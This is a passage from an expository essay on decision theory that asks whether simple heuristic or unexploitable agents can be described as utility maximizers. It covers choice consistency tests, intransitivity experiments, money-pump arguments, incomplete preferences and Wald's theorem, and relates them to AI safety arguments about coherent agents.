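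The catcher's strategy for a ball like this depended on the conditions. If its reactions were slow but the ball's flight was predictable, it looked once and ran to where it predicted the ball would land. If the flight was unpredictable, it kept turning round to check, and if its reactions were also slow, it missed. For a catcher starting closer to the landing point, an unpredictable flight favoured watching the ball all the way, as the heuristics require.

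### What the cost function adds

The cost function gives a fixed-outcome representation of a catcher's run, but the researchers had to include terms for effort and uncertainty to get it. The aim of catching the ball would not have picked out a single run on its own. A catcher who has 3 seconds to cover 6 metres needs to average only 2 metres per second, so he could sprint to the landing point and wait, or stroll and then hurry, and catch the ball either way.

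The researchers chose w₀ and w₁ to approximate the probability of a catch, which gives those weights a clear meaning. They also had to decide how much effort and uncertainty along the way should count, how noisy the catcher's vision was, how unpredictable the ball was, and how long the catcher took to react. They took the catcher's running speeds from human records, including Usain Bolt's. With different choices, the ideal catcher would run differently, so the finding that the heuristics match the best policy applies to plausible settings and fairly slow balls.

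The "best" policy is also only approximately the best. The simulated catcher plans as if its future observations of the ball will match its predictions exactly, which the researchers acknowledge is not truly optimal. It models the ball's flight as a simple curve with random disturbances, so, like Simon's production planners, it solves a simplified problem.

For ordinary fly balls, an observer could predict a player's run with either the cost function or a heuristic, and the heuristic is easier to use. But the observer can apply the cost function unchanged to a new kind of ball. It predicts that a player will turn and run when the ball is too fast, and Belousov and colleagues cite a physicist's remark that the best outfielders can do this. That is encouraging, but they did not compare the simulated runs with measurements of people chasing such balls. Their results on noise and delay suggest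 that players should look back more often when gusts of wind make the ball's flight harder to predict, which would be a good prediction to test.

A player who turns his back on the ball must be using something besides the gaze heuristic. Belousov and colleagues take this as a sign that he is predicting the ball's flight with an internal model. He might instead have a second rule, such as "if it is going well over your head, turn, run and look back", and a good enough set of rules could match the ideal policy over a wide range of balls. The range over which he behaves as if he were optimizing then depends on which rules he has. A robot with only the gaze heuristic would keep its eyes on the fast ball, run backwards and miss, however well the cost function had predicted its earlier catches.

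## Which simple rules choose as a utility function would

A robot that runs backwards and misses a fast ball is not maximizing its chance of a catch, but its choices might still fit some other utility function. Step 3 of the argument under test requires only that some utility function fits. For choices without uncertainty, economists know exactly which patterns of behaviour fit a utility function over options described in advance, so we can check each simple rule against those patterns.

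### A test for any rule

If an agent picks exactly one option from every menu it might face, its *choice function* is the list of these picks. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, test choice functions with a condition called property α: if the agent picks an option from a large menu, it must also pick that option from any smaller menu that still contains it. Someone who orders soup from the full menu should still order soup when the kitchen runs out of fish. Sen's dinner guest violated this condition when she declined the last apple.

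An agent that always takes the highest-ranked option satisfies property α, because removing other options leaves the highest-ranked one in place. The converse also holds if the number of options is finite. The agent's pick from the full set ranks first, its pick from the remaining options ranks second, and so on until none are left. For any menu, the agent picked the highest-ranked option while the rest of that menu was still available, because the rest ranks lower. By property α, it therefore picks the same option when offered only that menu. Any numbers that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom give a utility function.

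Most arbitrary behaviour fails this test, so a fixed-outcome representation is not trivial. Of the 24 possible choice functions on three options, only six fit a ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 do. An agent that picked at random from every menu of those four options would pass about once in 864 attempts.

### Satisficing in a fixed order

Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one who is good enough. If nobody is, she hires the last one. Suppose candidates a, b, c and d have abilities 5, 7, 3 and 9, and she wants at least 6. She hires b whenever b applies, and d if d applies and b doesn't. If only a and c apply, she hires c, who comes last. Her choices fit the ranking b, d, c, a.

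The same construction works for any satisficer who meets the options in a fixed order. The satisfactory options rank highest, in the order she meets them, and the unsatisfactory ones rank below them in reverse order. This kind of satisficing therefore passes the test, and the employer is an as-if maximizer.

However, she does not maximize ability. The ranking by ability is d, b, a, c, so she hires the weaker candidate when b competes with d and when a competes with c. If she kept the same standard but interviewed in reverse alphabetical order, she would hire the most able candidate every time. An observer who fits a utility function to her choices therefore learns partly about her standard and partly about the order in which she interviews.

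### When the order changes

If the employer sees the same candidates in a different order each week, she may hire b one week and d the next. No ranking without ties can fit both choices. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) covers such cases by letting choices depend on the order of the options. In this setting, a satisficer maximizes a utility function with two levels, 1 for satisfactory options and 0 for the rest. She breaks ties by taking the first option if the tied options are satisfactory and the last if they are not. This is the two-valued function that Simon gave the house seller, with a rule for ties added.

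Rubinstein and Salant prove that a choice rule fits some ranking with ties broken this way (always the first or always the last at each level) exactly when removing an option the agent would not have picked never changes what it picks. The two-level function meets this condition but predicts less than a full ranking does. An observer who can't see the order of the interviews can predict that the employer will hire b or d, but not which.

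Many people search lists in ways that break the condition. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal that had room for one of seven recommended papers, with time to read only three. About 39% said they would read the first three, and 19% chose the first, the middle and the last. Suppose paper 5 is the best. An editor who reads the first, middle and last papers reads 1, 4 and 7, so she misses it. If two more papers are added to the end of the list, she reads 1, 5 and 9 and picks paper 5.

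An editor who reads the first three can fail in a similar way, because if paper 1 is crossed out, the editor reads paper 4 instead. Both editors may be consistent in judging the papers they read, but their choices fit no ranking because which papers they read depends on what else is on the list.

### When the standard changes

Simon's satisficers raise or lower their aspiration levels with experience, and this can also break property α. Suppose a woman looking for a flat uses the first one she sees as her standard and takes the next one that beats it, or the last one if none does. If she sees flats of quality 5, 7 and 9 in that order, she takes the 7. If the 5 were not available, the 7 would set her standard and she would take the 9. No fixed ranking fits both choices, even with ties broken by position, because removing a flat she rejected changes her choice.

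She may still be choosing sensibly. If she knows little about the market, a poor first flat is evidence that most flats are poor, which makes the 7 look unusually good. An expected utility maximizer who was learning about the market would also use early offers to decide which later ones to accept.

Osborne and Rubinstein quote an older example of the same effect from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that snails and frog's legs are also available. He detests both, but he switches to steak, presumably because he thinks a kitchen that serves such dishes can cook a good steak. His choices fit a ranking if we count steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one as different outcomes.

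That explanation can be tested, as could the dinner guest's politeness. If a friend has recommended the chef, the diner should order steak even without hearing about the snails. If the flat hunter gets reliable figures on every flat in town, she should stop reacting to the first flat she sees if she was learning from it, but not if she was merely following the rule.

Other rules fail because they refer to the menu itself. A customer who always buys the middle size of coffee takes the third of five sizes, but switches to the fourth if the two smallest sell out. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions about cameras:

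| Camera | Average rating | Megapixels | Chosen from A and B | Chosen from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 6 | 48% | 30% |
| B | 8.3 | 9 | 52% | 68% |
| C | 8.1 | 7 | not offered | 2% |

If everyone satisfied property α, adding C could not make B more popular, because anyone who picked B from three cameras would also pick it from two. Some participants may have looked for a camera that clearly beat another. B beats C on both counts, but neither A nor B beats the other on both.

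### Checklists

A used-car buyer might work through a list of yes-or-no questions. After each question she drops every car that gets a no, unless that would leave her with none. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, show that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximizing utility. Suppose that her questions, in order, are those in the table, and give each yes the number of points shown:

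| Car | Under $30,000? (8) | At least 150 hp? (4) | Under $20,000? (2) | At least 200 hp? (1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000, 160 hp | yes | yes | yes | no | 14 |
| $29,000, 210 hp | yes | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| $29,000, 160 hp | yes | yes | no | no | 12 |
| $19,000, 140 hp | yes | no | yes | no | 10 |

Whichever of these cars are on the lot, the checklist leaves her with the one with the highest total. These points are the same noncompensatory weights that fit take-the-best. In a 2008 version of their paper, Mandler and colleagues get the utility function by reading the answers as the digits of a binary number, which gives the same ranking.

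Each question concerns only one feature, yet the buyer trades price off against power. She will pay $10,000 more to go from 140 to 160 horsepower, but not to go from 160 to 210. If she kept adding finer price and power cutoffs to the end of her list, her choices would approach those of someone whose utility rises with every saving and every increase in power. The trade-off would still not be smooth, because she would choose any car under $30,000 over any car above that price, however powerful. A buyer for whom the tiniest saving outweighed any amount of power could not use such a checklist, because she would need infinitely many questions about price before she reached one about power.

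Checklists can also be short. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, enough to sort options into more than a million levels of preference. Mandler and colleagues present this as a reply to Simon, who wrote that maximizing may place a "heavy (often unbearable)" burden on the person deciding. Their result shows that someone with a good checklist can maximize with very little effort.

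Writing the checklist may be much harder than using it. Three questions can reproduce a given ranking of eight hotels only if the first is equivalent to "is it one of the best four?", and anyone who can write that question already knows a good deal about the ranking. A traveller who starts from natural questions, such as whether a hotel has a pool, will maximize whatever utility function those questions imply, but that function may be a poor guide to which hotels she would enjoy.

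Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. Their example is a rule for deciding whether to give an antibiotic to a young child with pneumonia. The doctor withholds it if the child has had a fever for less than two days, withholds it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. A checklist with a single property, shared by exactly the treatments this rule recommends, would give the same decisions, but it would not help a doctor who didn't already know the rule.

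### A rule that produces a cycle

A checklist always gives a ranking because each question concerns one option at a time, so a car gets the same answers whatever other cars are on the lot. A rule that depends on the difference between two options may not give a ranking.

Suppose that a shop sells headphones for $10, $13 and $16, with quality scores of 1, 2 and 3. A shopper takes the cheaper pair if the prices differ by more than $5, and otherwise takes the better pair. Her choices are:

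- $13 over $10, because the prices differ by only $3 and the $13 pair is better;
- $16 over $13, for the same reason;
- $10 over $16, because the prices differ by $6.

No utility function over the three pairs fits this cycle, as with the cycle of fruit. Whichever pair she chooses from all three, she would reject it for one of the others if the third were out of stock, which breaks property α. A seller who noticed the cycle might charge her for each step around it.

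Whether the shopper's choices fit a ranking depends on how her threshold compares with the price differences in the shop. If she ignored differences of up to $6, she would always take the better of two pairs. If she ignored only differences of less than $3, she would always take the cheaper. Her choices would fit a ranking in either case. She could also replace the threshold with a checklist that has a fixed cutoff, first checking whether a pair costs less than $15 and then taking the better one. This gives the ranking $13, $10, $16.

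A shopper can have the same cycle even if she ignores no information. Suppose she counts each extra point of quality as 10 and each price difference as its square, because large differences strike her as much worse than small ones. A $3 difference counts as 9, which is less than the 10 for one point of quality, so she takes the better pair. A $6 difference counts as 36, which is more than the 20 for two points, so she takes the cheaper pair. The cycle comes from how she compares differences, which need not involve a heuristic.

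### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such cycles in people. He used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

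He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. The priority heuristic gives a similar pattern if chances within ten percentage points of each other count as close. Someone using it chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *d* for the larger prize, but *d* over *a* for the better chance.

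In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard students leaned towards this pattern. Tversky tested those eight in five weekly sessions, in which each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times and played one chosen gamble per session for real money. One student chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, but e over a 85% of the time. By Tversky's statistical test, five of the eight had cycles too strong to attribute to chance. Another student described what was, in effect, a threshold rule, and when asked whether it could lead to cycles, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

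Tversky also varied the gambles in a single session with 36 other students. With the original set, 13 showed the pattern he was looking for. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, only 6 did. A threshold rule predicts a decline because wider gaps are harder to ignore.

### Doubts about the cycles

Two critics found an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985, according to Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) in *Violations of transitive preference*. Under the critics' corrected test, which was conservative, only one of the eight students had a significant cycle. Ranyard and colleagues used a more accurate method and found that three did.

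A deeper doubt is that people's preferences may change from one occasion to the next. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give the example of a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two suggested places is nearer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings by distance are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The totals form a cycle, although she follows a consistent ranking each day.

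Changing rankings can't explain every set of totals, however. If each choice comes from some ranking, then for any three options x, y and z

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where P is the probability of each choice. The reason is that whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z. The professor's totals just satisfy this, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. For Tversky's student, taking a, c and e as the three options, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. He should have taken a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, but did so only three times.

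Three instead of six could be due to chance, and the standard test does not reject this condition for him. Regenwetter and colleagues examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others and concluded that violations were about as common as chance would produce. They argue that nobody has yet shown beyond reasonable doubt that individuals have cyclical preferences.

Ranyard and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications by comparing how well rival models explain each person's choices. For 35% of the 116 participants, they found strong support for a model in which the most likely choices form a cycle. The proportion is higher among those fully tested, because the 116 include 26 people whom two of the studies screened out before further testing. The student with the 1.15 was one of the clearest cases. Birnbaum (2021) used gambles designed to produce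 a different cycle and presented each choice 60 times. He found significant evidence that seven of 22 participants had cyclical preferences at least part of the time, though most participants' choices were consistent with a ranking.

The later evidence makes it likely that some people do choose in cycles, but threshold rules appear to explain only a small share of those cycles. In the best model for most of the cases that Ranyard and colleagues identified, people weigh differences in prize against differences in chance, like the shopper who squares price differences. These experimenters also chose gambles that were likely to elicit cycles, and the mistakes cost little money. A student who takes a instead of b gives up 12 cents on average. An agent could have many cycles of this size and still succeed by any ordinary standard.

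### Testing what people buy

Outside the laboratory, nobody sees an agent choose from every possible menu, and an economist may have only a record of what someone bought at various prices. The usual test for such records is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice indicates that the first is at least as good for her. If the other bundle cost less, her choice indicates that the first is strictly better, assuming that she always wants more of something. The axiom rules out any circle of such comparisons that includes a strict one.

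The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when the whole record fits some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good. An observer can therefore check whether such a function exists without guessing its form.

Two shoppers who follow equally simple rules show how the test works. Each spends $10 a week on tea and coffee. Tea costs $2 a packet and coffee $1 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. One shopper always spends $4 on the more expensive drink and $6 on the cheaper one. The other takes a high price as a sign of quality and spends $8 on the more expensive drink and $2 on the cheaper one.

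| | First week (tea, coffee) | Second week (tea, coffee) | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 on the dearer drink | (2, 6) | (6, 2) | $14 |
| $8 on the dearer drink | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | $8 |

The shopper who spends $4 on the more expensive drink passes. In each week, she couldn't afford the bundle she bought in the other, so her choices don't conflict. One utility function that fits them is the smaller of 2T + C and T + 2C, where T and C are the numbers of packets of tea and coffee. In the first week, 2T + C is the cost of a bundle in dollars, so no bundle she can afford has a utility above 10. The bundles she buys in both weeks have a utility of 10.

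No utility function that rises with both goods fits the choices of the shopper who spends $8 on the more expensive drink. In the first week she bought (4, 2) for $10 when she could have had (2, 4) for $8, so (4, 2) must have the higher utility. But in the second week she bought (2, 4) when (4, 2) cost only $8, which requires the opposite ranking.

Afriat also proposed the *efficiency index*, which measures how badly a record fails. For a given fraction e, a purchase counts as evidence that the chosen bundle is at least as good as another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In this example, the shopper spent $10 each time and the alternative would have cost $8. At any e above 0.8, each bundle still comes out strictly better than the other. At e = 0.8, the alternative costs exactly the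 limit, so the bundles come out equally good and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, while a perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

The index can be interpreted as a measure of waste. Under the utility function above, both of her bundles have a utility of 8, and in either week she could have reached 8 by spending $8. Her choices are therefore consistent with maximizing that function while wasting a fifth of her money. This doesn't show that she has that utility function, and if she cares about something else, she may be wasting more.

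A perfect index can also mean very little, because random choices can produce one. Someone who spent the $10 at random each week, with every point on the budget line equally likely, would contradict herself only if she bought a lot of the more expensive drink in both weeks. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, so she would get a perfect index eight times out of nine. Luck is much less likely to produce a perfect index when there are more purchases and prices vary more. Researchers who use the index to compare groups of people therefore need to know how random shoppers would score on the same budgets.

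## Whether an agent that cannot be exploited must maximize expected utility

A shopper who chooses consistently among known options has a utility function, but only in the sense of a ranking. Expected utility also depends on how far apart the utilities are, because it is an average. A house seller who assigns utilities of 0, 8 and 10 to prices of $9,000, $16,000 and $20,000 prefers a certain $16,000 to an even chance of $9,000 or $20,000, which has an expected utility of 5. If her utilities were 0, 4 and 10, she would rank the prices in the same order but take the gamble.

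### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when an agent's preferences determine such numbers. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. Let pX + (1 − p)Z stand for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms are:

- **Completeness:** For any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
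- **Transitivity:** If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Continuity:** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.
- **Independence:** If it prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0.

An agent obeys all four axioms exactly when some utility function u has this property: the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M if and only if

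sum of L(o) × u(o) ≥ sum of M(o) × u(o),

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of outcome o, and the sums cover all outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes.

We can derive utilities from the seller's prices. We set the utility of $9,000 at 0 and that of $20,000 at 10. She finds a gamble between $20,000 and $9,000 worse than a sure $16,000 if the chance of $20,000 is too low, and better if it is high enough, so at some chance in between she must find the two equally good. If that chance is 80%, the utility of $16,000 is 8. By independence, we can then replace $16,000 with this gamble in any other lottery without changing how she ranks that lottery.

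The theorem is about agents that already obey the axioms, not about rivals or losses. To get from step 2 of the argument to step 3, one must also show that breaking an axiom leads to losses.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

The usual way to show this is a money pump, such as the taxi rides that cost the traveller $150. In the fruit cycle, a shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to an orange, and an orange to an apple, and a trader charges her $0.10 for each swap. Starting with an apple, she pays to swap it for an orange, then a pear, then an apple again, so she ends up with the fruit she started with and $0.30 less.

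Gustafsson (2022) defends arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* but does not find this version convincing, because the shopper may lose money only because she does not know what offers are coming. If she knows about all three offers, she can see that she would accept the last one, so buying the pear would leave her with an apple. She prefers the orange to the apple, so she buys the orange for $0.10, which is a trade she wants, and stops there.

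Gustafsson's improved pump works on people who look ahead. The trader offers to go away for $0.10. If the shopper refuses, he will offer her a pear for her apple at no charge, and if she refuses that, an orange for her apple. She knows she would accept the orange, and she prefers a pear to an orange, so she would take the pear. But she would rather pay $0.10 and keep her apple than end up with a pear, so she pays. She could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson gets such a person to pay more than $1,000,000.

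A heuristic agent that judges each offer on its own has the opposite weakness:

| | Trader who charges for each swap | Trader who charges to go away |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer on its own | Apple, $0.30 poorer | Orange, no fee |
| Looks ahead | Orange, $0.10 poorer | Apple, $0.10 poorer |

Only the shoppers who end up with an apple have paid for something they already had. So to exploit a shopper, the trader must know how she thinks as well as what she prefers.

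### The case for the inference

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that agents can be exploited unless they maximize expected utility, and that an advanced AI would remove such weaknesses from itself. Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital entry about the taxi traveller, has made a similar case for years. Levine has recently made a more cautious version of the argument, in which competition may over time select for agents that a maximization model describes well, and reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with numerical rewards, builds in an explicit objective. Levine adds that a system trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal.

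Cycles are only one way to break the axioms. The priority heuristic, for example, breaks independence. Someone who uses it takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40. Now suppose she gets the option she chooses only if she first wins a draw with a one-in-four chance of success. Her choice is then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The worst outcomes are equal and their probabilities are only five percentage points apart, so she compares the best outcomes and chooses the chance of $40. Independence requires the same choice in both cases, because the draw adds the same chance of nothing to each option.

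A trader can exploit this too. She holds a ticket for an 80% chance of $40, valid only if she wins the draw, and the trader will offer her $30 for it if she wins. She foresees that she would accept, which would leave her with a 25% chance of $30 overall. She prefers the 20% chance of $40, so she pays the trader $0.10 before the draw to stay away. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the later offer. If she judges each choice as it comes, she never pays the fee.

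Gustafsson concludes that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a money pump for continuity. He aims to show that violating the axioms is irrational. He doesn't assume that the required trades are likely or claim that consistent preferences are useful. Step 3 is a prediction about successful agents, so it needs a further reason to think they will meet such trades or prepare for them.

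### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that writers on AI had spent years citing "coherence theorems" that do not exist. He meant theorems proving that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not prove this, and neither does Savage's later theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

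*Dutch book* theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Someone who thinks that rain has a 60% chance and that no rain also has a 60% chance will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will pay, so he is sure to lose $0.20. But someone with consistent beliefs can still have cyclical preferences.

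Thornley's main complaint is that the arguments neglect completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't maximize expected utility, and Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, though the pump for cycles like the shopper's does not. Yudkowsky replied that the gap is easy to fill, because an agent with no preference between two things has no reason to object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps close a cycle.

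Another reply is that theorems are only a small part of the evidence, because control theory, game theory and learning theory all use expected utility successfully. This success is a good reason to try expected utility as a model of goal-directed systems, but it doesn't show that every unexploited agent fits the model. Yudkowsky's reply is more specific, and we can check it by working through a case.

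### Options that an agent cannot compare

A woman has won a piano and may exchange it for a holiday. She prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent, because adding $10 to one prize doesn't make her prefer it. Call the piano A, the piano less $10 A−, and the holiday B. She prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give A and A− the same utility as B, and therefore the same utility as each other, even though she prefers A.

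A trader offers her B for A, and she has no objection. He then offers her A− for B, and again she has no objection. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

But the woman with the piano could refuse either swap without going against any preference, whereas the shopper with cyclic preferences preferred each fruit she bought. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, treats completeness as an exception among the axioms because an agent that violates it may pursue a dominated strategy but need not.

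Thornley suggested a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to take anything worse than something it has already turned down. The woman has given up A, so she refuses A− and keeps B. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so the rule never makes her act against her preferences. She only has to remember what she has turned down, which a heuristic agent could easily do.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles never knowingly accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain if it follows a particular rule for comparing whole plans. The agent discards any plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would, chooses freely among the rest, and uses its earlier options to break later ties. The result also covers uncertain outcomes, as long as the agent reasons backward from its later choices.

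Comparing whole plans matters when one trade makes a better one possible. Suppose the trader would give the woman B for A, and then A plus $10 for B. If she accepts only swaps she prefers to keeping what she has, she keeps A and misses the $10. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A, because the woman knows another plan would get her A plus $10.

Thornley's rule would also protect the shopper whose fruit preferences form a cycle. After trading her apple for an orange, she would refuse a pear, because she prefers the apple she gave up to a pear. But she also prefers a pear to the orange she is holding, so in her case the rule overrides a preference. She would avoid exploitation even though no utility function fits her choices between pairs of fruit.

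### Does it matter what the agent has already turned down?

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. Once the woman has given up the piano, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and only the options still open to her should affect her choice. In that case A− is as reasonable a choice as B, and a careful person must guard against making it. He builds a pump that exploits this caution. The trader makes up to four offers, and the series ends as soon as she accepts one:

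1. Pay $10 and keep the piano.
2. Pay $20 and keep the piano.
3. Swap the piano for the holiday.
4. Swap the piano for the holiday less $10.

She might choose either way at the last offer. Refusing the plain holiday is therefore risky, because she might end up with the holiday less $10 and can't end up with anything she prefers to the holiday. So she would take the plain holiday if he offered it. This means that when he asks for $20, she is in effect choosing between the piano less $20 and the holiday, and again she might choose either way. Refusing the $10 fee is then risky too, because she might end up paying $20, so she pays $10 to keep a piano she already owned.

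A woman who follows Thornley's rule does not need to guard against exploitation. If she has refused to pay $10, she will not pay $20, and if she has refused the holiday, she will not accept it with $10 deducted. She can safely keep the piano for nothing. Gustafsson may be right that an ideally rational person ignores the options she has turned down, but step 3 concerns how agents that avoid exploitation behave, and this woman avoids it by remembering those options.

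### Do incomplete preferences complete themselves?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They picture it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
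| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Over 100 hypothetical evenings, they have mushroom on half and could swap it for anchovy, and they have anchovy on the other half and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones. If each gives up his veto, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, and each gains 50 units of utility in total.

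When one kind of evening is more common, the friends can draw lots at the start to decide who gives up a veto. They set the odds so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. The pair then behaves like a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable.

Commenting on their article, Thornley replied that the friends lose out because of the veto rule. If they know they can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, they can agree to that sequence without settling how anchovy compares with the others. If they don't know, they won't notice what they have missed and so will have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that a real agent may look ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. Thornley responded that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as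 a lottery and compare that lottery with its other options.

Thornley accepts that the argument has some force when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. This case matters for heuristic agents, because evolution or training often chooses their rules. Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and it is equally likely that choosing B would lead to an improved A or that choosing A would lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is

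½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. The designer gains nothing by making it always choose A or always choose B.

The other dispute is about how Petersen's rule affects an agent's preferences. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth argued that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves, for settings without chance events, that the agent's choices stay arbitrary if no new options appear. If new options appear, and the agent can compare options only within separate groups, it can still choose arbitrarily among the best options from each group.

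Both have a point, because they discuss different versions of the as-if claim. Any single series of the woman's choices fits a complete ranking, so it matches what some maximizer would do. If she gives up the piano for the holiday and then refuses the piano less $10, she seems to prefer the holiday. But an observer who relies on this will often be wrong on another day, when the only options are the holiday and the piano less $10 and she picks one at random. She has no predictive representation, because no ranking, even one with ties, fits her choices over many such days.

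*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper, warns that a fully rational agent may look only boundedly rational when it is forced to choose between options it can't compare. The paper criticizes the usual way of collecting data for aligning AI systems with human values, which requires people to always say which of two alternatives they prefer.

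### What Wald's theorem adds

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved the *complete class theorem*, which is about policies for acting on evidence when the agent doesn't know the true state of the world. Under suitable conditions, any policy that is not dominated maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

A stallholder can bring ice cream, which earns $20 in sun and loses $10 in rain, or umbrellas, which do the reverse. If she always brings half of each, she earns $5 in either kind of weather. But a free forecast is right 80% of the time, and bringing whatever suits the forecast earns her an average of

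0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $10 = $14

in either kind of weather. Always bringing half of each is therefore a dominated strategy. Following the forecast is not. It maximizes expected earnings for anyone who, before hearing the forecast, puts the chance of sun between 20% and 80%. The stallholder needs no such probability herself, so a very simple rule makes her an as-if maximizer.

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Wald's theorem thus derives probabilities from the absence of domination. But it starts with a numerical value for every result in every state. This assumes completeness and transitivity, so the theorem does not apply to the woman who can't compare a piano with a holiday.

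The theorem also requires that the agent be able to randomize among its options. Suppose there is no forecast and the stall has room for only one of two kinds of stock. A stallholder whose rule is "never risk a loss" stays at home and earns nothing. Neither kind of stock dominates staying at home, because each loses money in one kind of weather. But whatever the chance of sun, one of the two kinds earns at least $5 on average, so staying at home never maximizes expected earnings. If she can toss a coin to choose her stock, she averages $5 in either weather, which dominates staying at home.

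### An agent that breaks an axiom on purpose

Barrington proposes building AI systems that don't maximize expected value. They would have absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no benefit could outweigh. Because almost any action carries some risk of killing someone, the systems would disregard risks that are small enough.

In one example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is next, firing would kill her, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is next, firing would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was next, he would have a duty not to fire. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to fire. But he doesn't know, a 1% risk of killing her is small enough to disregard, and many lives may depend on his firing, so he should fire. This conclusion violates Savage's *sure-thing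 principle*, which is closely related to independence: if you should do the same thing whether or not something is true, you should also do it when you don't know whether it is true.

Ronnie would presumably pay to stop anyone from checking the chamber, which looks like a weakness that a trader could exploit. Barrington answers that such an agent is not worse off by its own standards, because it does not judge acts only by their outcomes. He also doesn't expect training to remove the duties, because trainers could penalize a system for taking too great a risk even when nothing went wrong. Maximizing value at the expense of its duties would then not bring the system more reward.

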